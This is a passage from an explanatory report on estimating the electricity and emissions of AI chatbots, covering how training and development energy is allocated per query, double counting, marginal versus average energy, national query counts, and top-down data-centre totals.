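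Training has no clear end date either, because developers keep adjusting a model after release, and each round uses additional electricity. A developer can treat an update as a new model with its own lifetime, which makes the per-query figure jump, or add the electricity to the original total and recalculate. There is no standard for choosing between these methods.

How much all this matters depends on how busy the model is. Bashir and colleagues calculate training's share of the emissions behind each request for a model whose final run used about 45 GWh:

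| What counts as training | At 10 million requests a day | At 100 million | At 2.5 billion | At 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the final run | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Research and development too | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Training is almost the whole footprint of a little-used model, so a figure that covers only inference leaves out nearly all of it. For a service the size of ChatGPT, a training run of ordinary size is a modest addition. Grok 4's training run was about seven times larger than the one in the table.

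Allocating shared energy by token doesn't remove the difficulty. In Watershed's white paper *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up between 32% and 56% of an example company's AI emissions. The paper's default for a large provider spreads 10,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent over 100 trillion lifetime tokens, or 0.1 kg per million. But the BIRDS study estimates that the world uses 100 trillion tokens in a single day, so a model with a tenth of that traffic would reach its assumed lifetime total in ten days. The 10,000 tonnes, taken from Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.3, may also be far too low, since Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at about 150,000 tonnes. Replacing both numbers, and assuming one year of use at a tenth of world traffic, gives about 0.04 kg per million tokens, because the two corrections partly offset each other by chance.

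### Experiments and failed runs

The training total also depends on what counts as training. A developer tests designs, abandons some of them, restarts runs that crash, and generates artificial training data. In three cases collected by Bashir and colleagues, the final run accounted for 37% of project emissions for BLOOM, about 50% for OLMo (open models from the Allen Institute for AI), and 4% for Moshi (a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai). Dividing only the final run among queries would therefore leave out between half and 96% of the electricity. Under ISO 14044, a practitioner may omit only minor processes, and the omitted work is far too large to qualify.

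The correct multiplier for OLMo, total energy divided by the energy of the final runs, is about 1.5, not 2. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 459 MWh for development and 913 MWh for the final runs, so the final runs used two thirds of the total. Its abstract puts development at about 50% of training, which is easy to misread as half of the total. A follow-up by the same lead author misreports the earlier result in this way.

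The follow-up, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), covers Olmo 3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Development took 82% of the chip-hours, so counting only the final runs would understate the computing about fivefold. With synthetic data generation included, the whole project used 12.3 GWh, more than six times the 1.9 GWh used by the final runs. Development's share grew because models now go through more stages after the initial training, and each stage needs its own trials. That share was 68.5% in pre-training, the long first stage, and above 91% in every later stage.

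*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on Kyutai's internal logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, 1,472 of which failed. The project used about 5 GWh. Design and tuning took 71% of the computing, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, comparison experiments for the published paper and safety analyses 11%, and the final training runs the remaining 4%. Novelty explains much of why that last share was so small. Developing Moshi's fairly conventional language model took about 6.5 times the computing of its final run, while the new speech model built on top of it took around 40 times. Moshi's multiplier is therefore a poor guide to a model like Grok 4, which scaled up a predecessor.

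Large companies publish less, but two Chinese developers disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of the companies' final runs, and makes the same comparison for OpenAI's 2024 spending. The last column below applies each ratio to the 0.17 Wh from the two-year Grok 4 example.

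| Developer or model | Final runs as a share of | Share | Multiplier | 0.17 Wh becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2025 study | Electricity | 67% | 1.5 | 0.26 Wh |
| BLOOM | Emissions | 37% | 2.7 | 0.46 Wh |
| MiniMax | Compute spending | 22.6% | 4.4 | 0.75 Wh |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% | 5.6 | 0.95 Wh |
| Z.ai | Compute spending | 12.3% | 8.1 | 1.4 Wh |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Compute spending | 9.6% | 10.4 | 1.8 Wh |
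| Moshi | Chip-hours | 4% | 25 | 4.2 Wh |

The shares measure different things, so the ranking is only rough. Spending probably overstates the electricity used by experiments, because research chips are idle more often and draw less power when idle. During one late stage of Olmo 3's training, some chips were idle about three quarters of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 for busy ones. A multiplier of several times still seems safe for a leading company.

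Leaving this out of a national total omits a lot of electricity. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and assume prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the 1.26 kWh per chip-hour implied by the Grok 4 estimate, that comes to roughly 2 to 4 TWh. The conversion is crude, but even the low end is nearly seven times the 310 GWh that the ChatGPT chain gives for a year of answers. OpenAI is not unusual in spending heavily on development. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, of which about $4.1 billion went on training models.

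Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is one of the few that include a share of development. The guide doesn't give the split between answering and development. If the answer alone takes about 0.3 Wh, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4o, development accounts for the other 0.3 Wh. Over 2.5 billion messages a day, that would come to 274 GWh a year, about a tenth of the rough figure for OpenAI's research. Part of the gap is reasonable, since coding agents and business customers use the same models and should be assigned most of the development electricity if they account for most of the computing. But without the calculation, readers can't tell whether the rest was assigned to other users or left out.

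### Hardware, networks and devices

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises the most complete published analysis of a commercial chatbot's model, a life-cycle assessment of the French company's own Mistral Large 2. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. The functional unit for use is a 400-token answer from Le Chat, the company's assistant. The assessment includes server manufacturing and the electricity used by AI chips, processors and cooling, but excludes users' devices.

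One such answer emits 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent, uses 45 millilitres of water and depletes minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. For training, Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony-equivalent. It calls these the footprint of training but also the model's impact "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether they include the answers given in that time. If they cover training alone, about 18 billion answers would emit as much CO₂-equivalent as training did.

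Mistral gives no energy figure, and an estimate based on its emissions figure would depend heavily on the grid assumed. Suppose electricity accounts for about one gram of the 1.14 grams emitted. That gram corresponds to 2.9 Wh on the US average grid, at 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 17 Wh on the French grid where BLOOM was trained, at 57 grams. A national electricity total built on this study could be off by a factor of six because of the grid assumption alone, apart from any error in the number of queries.

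Mistral also published a chart that divides the impacts by stage. Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a blog post that shares the title of Mistral's announcement, sets out its contents:

| Stage | Greenhouse gases | Minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling for training and inference | 85.5% | 29% |
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 61% |
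| Users' equipment, including its manufacture | 3% | 7% |
| Data-centre construction | under 1% | 1.5% |
| Network traffic | under 1% | under 1% |
| Downloading data, developers' laptops | under 1% | under 1% |

As Willison complains, Mistral's chart combines training and inference in one row, which hides the split an analyst would need most. It does give a size for everything else. Bashir and colleagues cite Mistral for an embodied share of about 14.5%, but that figure covers everything except training and inference, including users' equipment. Servers alone account for 11% of the total.

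In other estimates, hardware manufacturing's share of emissions depends as much on the electricity as on the hardware. For Olmo 3, trained mainly in Texas, manufacturing accounted for 172 of 4,251 tonnes, or 4%. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the BLOOM model, reports a share of 14% for that model, which was trained on low-carbon French electricity. Olmo 3's figure also assumes that chips run around the clock for four years, which lowers the manufacturing emissions assigned to each hour of use. The data on manufacturing emissions are thin. The Olmo studies used the BLOOM researchers' figure of 463 kg per chip, including its part of the server, because Nvidia had published no usable figure. The Watershed white paper uses a newer Nvidia figure of 164 kg for the card alone.

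These are shares of emissions, so they can't be applied to a total in kilowatt-hours. A country's yearly AI electricity total should leave out manufacturing, because most of the chip factories are in other countries and their electricity is already counted in those countries' industrial consumption. A national carbon footprint of AI should include manufacturing, because it counts emissions along the supply chain of what people consume.

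Network energy is almost negligible for text. A 400-token answer is about 2 kilobytes. Sending that would take about 0.002 Wh even at 0.9 kWh per gigabyte, the mobile-network intensity that made The Shift Project's streaming figures so high. The app sends more than the bare text, and images and video require far more data, so network energy is negligible only for chat.

Devices' share can be larger than Mistral's 3%. A 30-watt laptop uses 0.5 Wh while its owner spends a minute reading an answer, which is more than Altman's figure for producing it. A phone uses much less. An AI total should still leave out device electricity, because the household or office total already includes it. Europe's Consumption Footprint likewise already counted the refrigerator's electricity under housing. The Watershed framework also excludes device electricity, because companies already report what their own laptops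 use. The exclusion matters for household equivalents, because a home's 10,500 kWh a year already covers the laptop used to read the chatbot's answers.

### Sharing out a foundation model

Dividing training energy by lifetime queries is harder when several companies run products on the same foundation model. A model that took 300 GWh to train might run inside a hospital's transcription tool, a coding assistant and a free chatbot. ISO 14044 gives practitioners three ways to handle such a shared burden, but Bashir and colleagues find that none fits well.

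System expansion avoids dividing the burden. In the textbook case, a power station also sells heat. The practitioner expands the system to include the heat, subtracts the fuel that ordinary boilers would have burned to make the same heat, and assigns the remaining fuel to electricity. This works because heat from a boiler is a fair substitute for heat from a power station. The transcription tool, the coding assistant and the chatbot do different jobs and can't replace one another, so Bashir and colleagues conclude that nobody can say where the expanded system would end.

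Physical allocation divides shared energy in proportion to a measurable quantity. If the hospital tool generates 20% of the tokens, the coding assistant 30% and the chatbot 50%, it assigns them 60, 90 and 150 GWh. Bashir and colleagues object that no one can see the total use of an open model, which anyone can download and run. The objection is weaker for a closed model that only its developer serves, because the developer bills by the token and knows the shares. The obstacles there are disclosure and the unsettled choice between tokens, requests and chip time.

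Economic allocation assigns each product a share of the energy in proportion to its revenue. If the free chatbot earns 10% of the revenue, its share is 30 GWh instead of 150, although it still accounts for half the work. Companies rarely disclose revenue by product, and the shares would change whenever prices changed.

Shared energy is even harder to divide when a small model is distilled from a large one. The small model needs less computing of its own because it builds on the large model's training. The Watershed white paper borrows its allocation rule from recycled aluminium, where the energy of remelting is assigned to the can made from scrap and the original smelter's emissions stay with the first product. Likewise, the rule assigns the small model the electricity the large one used to generate its training material, and assigns all of the large model's own training to the large model.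 This avoids double counting, but it also makes a distilled chatbot look very efficient because its figure leaves out the energy used to train the large model.

### Training counted twice, or not at all

If the hospital supplier, the coding company and the chatbot company each report the whole 300 GWh, a national total will include 900 GWh. The total will leave out the 300 GWh entirely if each company reports only the energy for its own adjustments and answers. Bashir and colleagues point out that thousands of organisations could each report the full training energy of Llama 3, Meta's open model. They sketch three possible conventions, none of which the industry has adopted: only the trainer reports training, the trainer publishes a share to add to each download or call, or each user declares a fraction and explains it.

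The same error arises between countries and between years. Suppose a developer trains the 300 GWh model in the United States, and half the queries come from abroad. A US total that includes data-centre electricity counts all 300 GWh. If other countries' totals use a per-query figure that includes training, they add another 150 GWh, and the world total comes to 450 GWh. Now suppose training electricity doubles every year, as the power needed to train leading models roughly has, and analysts spread each year's training over the following year's queries. Each yearly total would then include only half the training electricity used that year.

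Reinforcement learning creates a subtler overlap. In this late training stage, a model writes huge numbers of practice answers and a program scores them. In the 2026 study, Morrison and colleagues describe writing these answers as functionally identical to serving users. This work used 87% of the electricity in the stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. If an analyst estimates inference from every token generated on a company's machines and adds an estimate for training, they count the electricity for the practice answers twice.

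For electricity, the way out is to leave training out of the per-query figure and count it where and when the servers run. The Watershed white paper makes a similar recommendation for emissions, asking developers to report training as a separate line until the field agrees on how to divide it. A country's yearly AI electricity total would then treat the omitted items like this:

| Omitted item | Best available size | In the yearly electricity total? |
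|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Up to about 310 GWh for one model | Yes, on its own line, where the servers ran |
| Experiments and failed runs | From half as much as the final run to more than nine times as much, in most cases | Yes, on the same line |
| Hardware manufacture | 4–14% of emissions in three studies | No; in a carbon footprint, once |
| Networks | Under 1% of emissions | No, for text; already in telecoms electricity |
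| Users' devices | About 3% of emissions | No; already in household and office electricity |

The two training lines can't be calculated from the query count. They require a top-down estimate of the chips a country devotes to development.

### What one more query adds

Idle capacity also uses shared electricity, but that electricity is part of answering queries, so a national total should include it. The amount depends on the operator. Idle machines account for 0.02 of Google's 0.24 Wh. For BLOOM, the 2022 paper attributed 45 of the 81 tonnes from training, or 55%, to idle equipment. Bashir and colleagues, citing a later analysis of the same run, put idle servers and shared infrastructure together at 14.6 tonnes. The figure for electricity used by the chips' calculations hardly changed between the two analyses. The idle figures differ because the analyses assigned different amounts of the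 cluster's background load to BLOOM.

Dividing all the electricity by all the queries gives an average, and the average differs from what one more query adds. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues sent the same 2,400 prompts to a small model on a single chip at three speeds:

| How the prompts arrived | Chip electricity for 2,400 prompts | Average per prompt | Average power, from the running time |
|---|---|---|---|
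| One a second | 0.358 kWh | 0.15 Wh | About 530 W |
| Eight a second | 0.049 kWh | 0.020 Wh | About 570 W |
| All at once | 0.018 kWh | 0.0075 Wh | Near the chip's maximum |

At one prompt a second, the chip drew nearly as much power as it did at eight. The seven extra prompts each second added about 40 watts, or roughly 0.0015 Wh per extra prompt. That is a hundredth of the average energy per prompt at the slow rate and a thirteenth of the average at the faster one. The measurements cover only the chip and one small model, so the ratios won't carry over to ChatGPT. But they show that on a machine that is already running, an extra query adds much less energy use than the average per query.

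The effect also changes the comparison with training. By the same measurements, if prompts arrived one per second, this model would have to answer about 1 billion of them to emit as much as its training did. If prompts always arrived in full batches, it would have to answer about 21 billion.

A hypothetical service answers a billion queries a day. Its servers and cooling draw 8 megawatts regardless of traffic, and each query adds 0.05 Wh. The background load uses 192 MWh a day and the queries add 50 MWh, for an average of about 0.24 Wh per query. If a tenth of the queries stopped and the operator left every server running, this would save 5 MWh a day, or 2%. Multiplying the average by the number of missing queries would predict a saving of 24 MWh, which the operator could reach only by switching off a tenth of its servers.

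Whether fewer queries would reduce shared energy depends on timing. Operators install enough machines for the busiest hour, so fewer queries at three in the morning don't let them remove any, while a lasting drop at the daily peak lets them retire machines or delay buying them. A query at the peak can add more energy than the average query, because it may force the operator to install another server that stands partly idle for the rest of the day.

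A claim that people would save electricity by using chatbots less therefore needs the consequential figure, which is the change in electricity use when people send fewer queries. It should state how many fewer queries they would send and for how long. If one person skips one message, the saving is probably a small fraction of the 0.34 Wh average. If millions of people give up a service for years, the saving per query could approach that average. A national total needs the average, because the meter also records the electricity that idle machines use.

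Training and manufacture widen the gap between the two figures. Skipping a query recovers none of the 310 GWh already used to train the model, so the 0.17 or 1.7 Wh in the Grok 4 example doesn't belong in a savings claim, nor does any development share in Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh. Bashir and colleagues likewise exclude the emissions from making existing hardware from an operator's decision about where to send a request, but include them when reporting a footprint. A long fall in demand might persuade developers to train fewer models or buy fewer chips, but that is a forecast about companies' decisions, which no per-query figure includes.

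Labels don't always show which of the two a figure is. Mistral AI calls its 1.14 grams the "marginal impacts of inference", yet the figure includes a share of the emissions from making the servers. Not sending a message to Le Chat saves less than 1.14 grams, because the servers already exist.

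## How many queries does a country make, and where is the electricity used?

A national total also needs a count of queries, and the best public count for any chatbot comes from OpenAI's own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. Daily messages grew almost sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. These daily totals count every message on the consumer plans.

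The user count is less exact. Chatterji and colleagues counted logins, or browser cookies for people who hadn't logged in, so one person with a phone and a laptop can appear twice. Double counting doesn't affect the message total, but it means the average user sends somewhat more than 26 messages a week.

Since then OpenAI has mostly announced users instead of messages. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly a billion in June 2026. By early December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg. If each user still sent 26 messages a week, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion a day. At Altman's 0.34 Wh per message, those would use about 550 GWh a year, compared with 310 GWh for mid-2025.

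But the number of messages per user has probably risen. ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024 and received about a billion messages a day that December, or roughly 20 per user per week. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had joined six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up. If the whole user base had increased its use by 50% since July 2025, the yearly total would be about 820 GWh. That is probably too high, because new users, who send fewer messages, keep joining.

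A recent remark from OpenAI allows a rough check on the number of messages. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many "search-like" queries as Google. Google receives 5 trillion searches a year, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion prompts a day*, which reposts a TechCrunch article, so a fifth is about 2.7 billion a day. If "search-like" covers only messages seeking specific information, which were 24% of messages in the 2025 study, ChatGPT would receive about 11 billion messages a day. If it covers every request for information or advice, which was 49% of messages, the total would be 5.6 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not explained the comparison. OpenAI may also have counted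 the web searches that ChatGPT runs for itself, and one message can set off several. The number of ChatGPT messages in late 2026 is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### What a ChatGPT count leaves out

Even an exact count of ChatGPT messages would miss much of a country's AI use. Google and other search engines now show AI summaries above their results, even when the user hasn't asked for one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that six in ten said they read these summaries, while only about half used chatbots. If a fifth of Google's searches produced a summary, that would be 2.7 billion summaries a day worldwide, more than the number of messages ChatGPT received each day in July 2025. The one-fifth share is only an illustration, and a summary may use much more or much less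 energy than a chat answer.

Google alone receives more than the 10 billion searches a day that the IEA assumed for all search engines. At the IEA's 1 Wh per chatbot response, answering all of Google's searches with a chatbot would use 5 TWh a year, compared with 3.65 TWh for the IEA's 10 billion a day.

People also use AI in other products, such as email programs and phones. Nearly four in ten adults in the Pew survey said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% said they use chatbots that often. Some of the other interactions involve programs much simpler than a language model, so the gap can't be converted into a number of queries.

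Business use is probably the largest omission in energy terms. Companies can connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), and no person types those requests. The 2025 study covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so it excludes API traffic and the plans for businesses, enterprises and schools. Requests for technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. Those users make the heaviest requests. If a chat message and its answer take about a thousand tokens, 4.4 billion messages would account for about 4% of the *BIRDS* study's daily world token traffic. Many of the other tokens may be cache reads, which use little energy, so chat's share of the energy could be larger.

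Other companies' chatbots are taking a growing share of the market. Fortune (2026) reports data from the mobile app tracker Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Estimates based only on ChatGPT would therefore also understate growth in chatbot use. If total chatbot traffic had doubled over that year and each chatbot's traffic had been proportional to its app share, ChatGPT's traffic would have grown by only 31%.

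### Messages by country

At 0.34 Wh each, the 330 million US messages a day in OpenAI's July 2025 count would use 41 GWh a year. OpenAI's first country-by-country data, released in August 2026 in *From asking to doing* (2026), rank countries by messages per person but don't give the number of messages. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the second quarter. Ranks can't show how much electricity a country uses, because a country that climbs ten places may have doubled its use or raised it by 5%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, also uses ranks and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

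Other national figures count users. Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI at the end of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64.0%. These estimates rely on data from Microsoft's own products. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which sets out the method, explains that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. Two months later, the Pew survey found that about half of US adults used chatbots. Growth over two months can't explain much of that gap. The two figures cover different age groups, and someone who opens a chatbot once a month may count as a user in a survey but not in Microsoft's data.

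How often people use chatbots matters more for electricity use than how many people use them. About a quarter of the adults in the Pew survey used chatbots daily, including 12% who used them several times a day and 4% who used them almost constantly. Another quarter used them less than daily, and about half did not use them at all.

### An estimate for US residents

With about 267 million adults in the United States, a simple estimate runs as follows:

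> 267 million adults × 25% who use chatbots daily ≈ 67 million people
>
> 67 million people × 10 messages a day ≈ 670 million messages a day
>
> 670 million messages × 0.34 Wh × 365 days ≈ 83 GWh a year

The figure of ten messages a day is an assumption, because the Pew survey asked how often people use chatbots, not how many messages they send. The estimate also leaves out teenagers and everyone who uses a chatbot less than daily.

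The table changes one input at a time and then all three together. The energy range is Bahi's for a short chat answer.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who use chatbots daily | 16% | 50% | 53–166 GWh |
| Messages per person per day | 5 | 20 | 41–166 GWh |
| Energy per message | 0.16 Wh | 0.99 Wh | 39–241 GWh |
| All three | | | 12–965 GWh |

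The lowest of these totals is too low. The three low values together imply 214 million messages a day, but by OpenAI's count Americans were already sending 330 million a day to ChatGPT alone in July 2025. The three high values together imply 2.7 billion a day, which is more than ChatGPT received per day from the whole world that month.

The same count gives some support for the central estimate. The share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although they also changed the wording of the question. If messages grew in proportion, Americans would be sending ChatGPT about 430 million a day. Dividing by ChatGPT's 45.3% share of the app market gives about 940 million for all chatbots. The assumed 670 million lies between these two figures. App share is a weak guide to messages, so 940 million is very rough, but it suggests that ten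 messages a day per daily user is more likely too low than too high.

Multiplying 330 to 940 million messages a day by Bahi's range for energy per message gives 19 to 340 GWh a year. This is still an 18-fold range, and uncertainty about the energy per message contributes twice as much to it as uncertainty about the number of messages. The estimate covers only short chat answers, so it leaves out agents and any message that sets off a long series of model calls.

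The average number of messages also depends heavily on a few people. In this version, the shares come from the Pew survey and the message counts are invented:

| How often they use chatbots | Adults | Messages each per day (assumed) | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly (4%) | 10.7 million | 40 | 427 million |
| Several times a day (12%) | 32.0 million | 10 | 320 million |
| About once a day (about 9%) | 24.0 million | 3 | 72 million |
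| Less often (about 25%) | 66.8 million | 1 | 67 million |
| Total | 133.5 million | 6.6 on average | 886 million |

The total is about 110 GWh a year, and the 4% who use chatbots almost constantly send nearly half the messages. If they sent 100 messages a day instead of 40, the total would be 190 GWh. About 200 of the people Pew surveyed are in that group. Asking just those people to count their messages for a week would narrow the estimate more than surveying a larger sample would.

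### Residents and territory

The 83 GWh figure is the electricity used to answer queries from US residents, wherever the servers are. "America's AI electricity use" can also mean the electricity that data centres in the US use for AI, including for queries from abroad.

Emissions accounting has the same two meanings. A territorial account covers what factories, vehicles and power stations emit inside a country's borders, and governments use this kind of account when they report to the United Nations. A consumption-based account, such as Europe's Consumption Footprint, adds the emissions behind imports and subtracts those behind exports. For AI electricity the two are related like this:

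> residents' total = electricity used inside the borders − the part that serves users abroad + electricity used abroad to serve residents

If US data centres had answered every ChatGPT message in July 2025, the United States would have a territorial total of 310 GWh a year and a residents' total of 41 GWh. Every other country would have a territorial total of zero, and their residents' totals would add up to 269 GWh. Either method gives 310 GWh for the world. Adding the US territorial total to the other countries' residents' totals would give 579 GWh, almost twice the true figure.

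Ireland's data centres use far more electricity than its residents' AI queries would need. They use more than 20% of the country's electricity because technology companies serve much of Europe from there, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Ireland has about 5.4 million people. At the EU average of 6,200 kWh of electricity per person a year, the country would use about 33 TWh, and its data centres at least 6.7 TWh. If every resident, including children, sent ten chatbot messages a day at 0.34 Wh each, the messages would use 6.7 GWh a year, a thousandth as much. Data centres also handle email, streaming, banking and storage, but even if only a third of the Irish load were AI, roughly the world average, it would be more than 300 times the electricity used for the residents' messages.

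The United States hosts a large share of the world's AI computing but ranks 24th in Microsoft's table of users. Data centres use about 5% of the country's electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use about 2%. The share for all data centres is above 10% in several states and above a quarter in Virginia. Nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters.

Which total to use depends on the question. A grid planner in Virginia needs the territorial total, because local power lines have to carry the load even if the users live in Brazil. The residents' total is better for estimating how much electricity a country's residents use through chatbots, or for comparing people in different countries. Training energy is easy to include in a territorial total, but adding it to a residents' total would mean dividing it by the model's lifetime queries.

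A territorial total can also be incomplete if it is based only on utilities' sales. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies short of grid connections have started generating their own electricity, usually from natural gas, as xAI did in Memphis.

Geography seems to account for only a small part of the difference between the two US figures. The average American uses about twice as much electricity as the average EU resident, so 340 million people use about 4,200 TWh a year, and the 2% that goes to AI-focused data centres is about 84 TWh. The top of the range for US residents' chatbot use is 0.34 TWh. ChatGPT receives about 7.6 times as many messages worldwide as it does from the United States. If that ratio held for every chatbot and US data centres answered all the messages, the 0.34 TWh would rise to 2.6 TWh, about 3% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use there.

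## Does the scaled-up total match the electricity data centres use?

Worldwide, the gap is wider than in the United States. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. In Our World in Data's breakdown of the IEA figures, about 155 TWh of that went to AI-focused sites, which hold large numbers of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that train and run AI models). The ChatGPT chain gives 0.31 TWh a year, one five-hundredth of the AI-focused total. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% from 2024 to 2025, and that increase of about 52 TWh is roughly 170 times the ChatGPT figure.

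### Running the chain backwards

Suppose AI-focused sites did nothing but answer chat messages at Altman's 0.34 Wh each:

> 155 TWh a year ÷ 365 ≈ 425 GWh a day
>
> 425 GWh ÷ 0.34 Wh ≈ 1.25 trillion messages a day
>
> 1.25 trillion ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 150 messages a day for every person alive

That is 500 times the 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI reported, and about 90 times the number of searches Google receives daily. If we keep OpenAI's message count and solve for the energy instead, each message would have to use 170 Wh, which is more than Bahi's estimate for a task handed to a coding agent.

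Both results are absurd, so short chat messages can't account for most of the electricity. The small per-query numbers are consistent with the size of total use if most of the electricity goes to something else, though Hausfather remarks in The Climate Brink that they look inconsistent. The backwards calculation gives no reason to doubt either the 0.34 Wh or the 155 TWh. ChatGPT is one service, the chain covers only its answers, and AI-focused sites also train models and serve businesses. The border between AI-focused and other sites is blurred, so some AI work probably falls outside the 155 TWh.

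In slides presenting the work of Spencer and colleagues, the IEA similarly says that a year of data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for 500 tokens supports this. At that rate, 485 TWh would produce about 277,000 words a day for each of roughly 6 billion adults, or 18 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The 155 TWh used by AI-focused sites would alone produce enough for six hours of reading a day. These sites must therefore mostly produce text that nobody reads, such as a reasoning model's intermediate steps, or do something other than generate text.

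Spencer and colleagues compare their total of 3.65 TWh a year for 10 billion queries a day, a steady draw of about 0.4 gigawatts, with the tens of gigawatts of new capacity that leading AI companies are each seeking. They conclude that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, and note that no company that has published a per-query figure has also said how it will divide its capacity. Ritchie compares the same 3.65 TWh with the IEA's 155 TWh, gets about 2%, and asks what accounts for the other 98%. She adds that the gap doesn't call the 155 TWh into question, because the IEA counts servers instead of queries.

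### How analysts build a top-down total

The method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has estimated American data-centre electricity for two decades. The latest edition is by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They start from market analysts' data on how many servers and accelerators manufacturers ship each year, and assume a working life (five years for AI servers) to estimate how many are running. For 2024 this gives 30.9 million servers in the United States, 4.2 million of them with accelerators. They then estimate each type's average power, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply by the PUE. The IEA applies much the same method to the whole world and calculates a server's electricity like this:

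> average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power
>
> yearly electricity = average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Utilisation, the average share of a server's computing capacity in use, is hard to observe from outside and makes a large difference. The table applies the formula to a server with a maximum draw of 10 kW at a PUE of 1.13, the IEA's 2025 average for the largest cloud companies' sites. The percentages come from the scenarios Smith and colleagues modelled for 2030.

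| Server's work | Utilisation | Idle power, as a share of maximum | Average power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, main estimate | 20% | 20% | 3.6 kW | 36 MWh |
| Inference, high estimate | 30% | 30% | 5.1 kW | 50 MWh |
| Training | 80% | 20% | 8.4 kW | 83 MWh |

Changing from the first row to the second adds about 40% with no extra machines. In the Berkeley Lab model, the same change raises forecast US data-centre electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh.

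The shipment data are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts often estimate revenue from accelerator sales and convert it to a number of chips using an average selling price. Custom chips are the hardest to count, because companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design their own and rarely say how many they have installed. The available data assign all of the world's custom accelerators to the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe. Assuming that AI servers last four years instead of five lowers the 2030 forecast by 9%.

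Berkeley Lab and the IEA both call this method bottom-up because it builds a total from individual machines. It is top-down only relative to queries, which it doesn't count. A "bottom-up" estimate in a report on data centres therefore isn't necessarily energy per message multiplied by the number of messages.

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, according to Spencer and colleagues, who drew on the companies' own reports but had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water figures. That is about a quarter of the IEA's 2024 total for all data centres. The other three quarters depend much more on modelling.

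### How far the top-down totals disagree

| Area and year | Estimate by | Data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | Gartner, a market research firm | 447 TWh |
| World, 2025 | IEA | 485 TWh |
| World, 2025 | International Data Center Authority, a think tank | Roughly 600 TWh |
| World, 2025 | S&P Global, a financial data company | 788 TWh |
| United States, 2023 | Berkeley Lab, 2024 edition | 176 TWh |
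| United States, 2023 | IEA | 154 TWh |
| United States, 2024 | Berkeley Lab, 2026 edition | 192 TWh |
| United States, 2024 | IEA | 183 TWh |

Bahi quotes the Gartner figure and Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh. The figure in the third row is converted from a percentage. Storrow (2026) reports in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* that the think tank's estimate is nearly 2% of the world's electricity, compared with the IEA's 1.5%.

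The S&P figure, which the Energy Institute publishes in its annual statistical review, is about 60% above the IEA's. Our World in Data traces much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, about half to two thirds of the 303 TWh gap.

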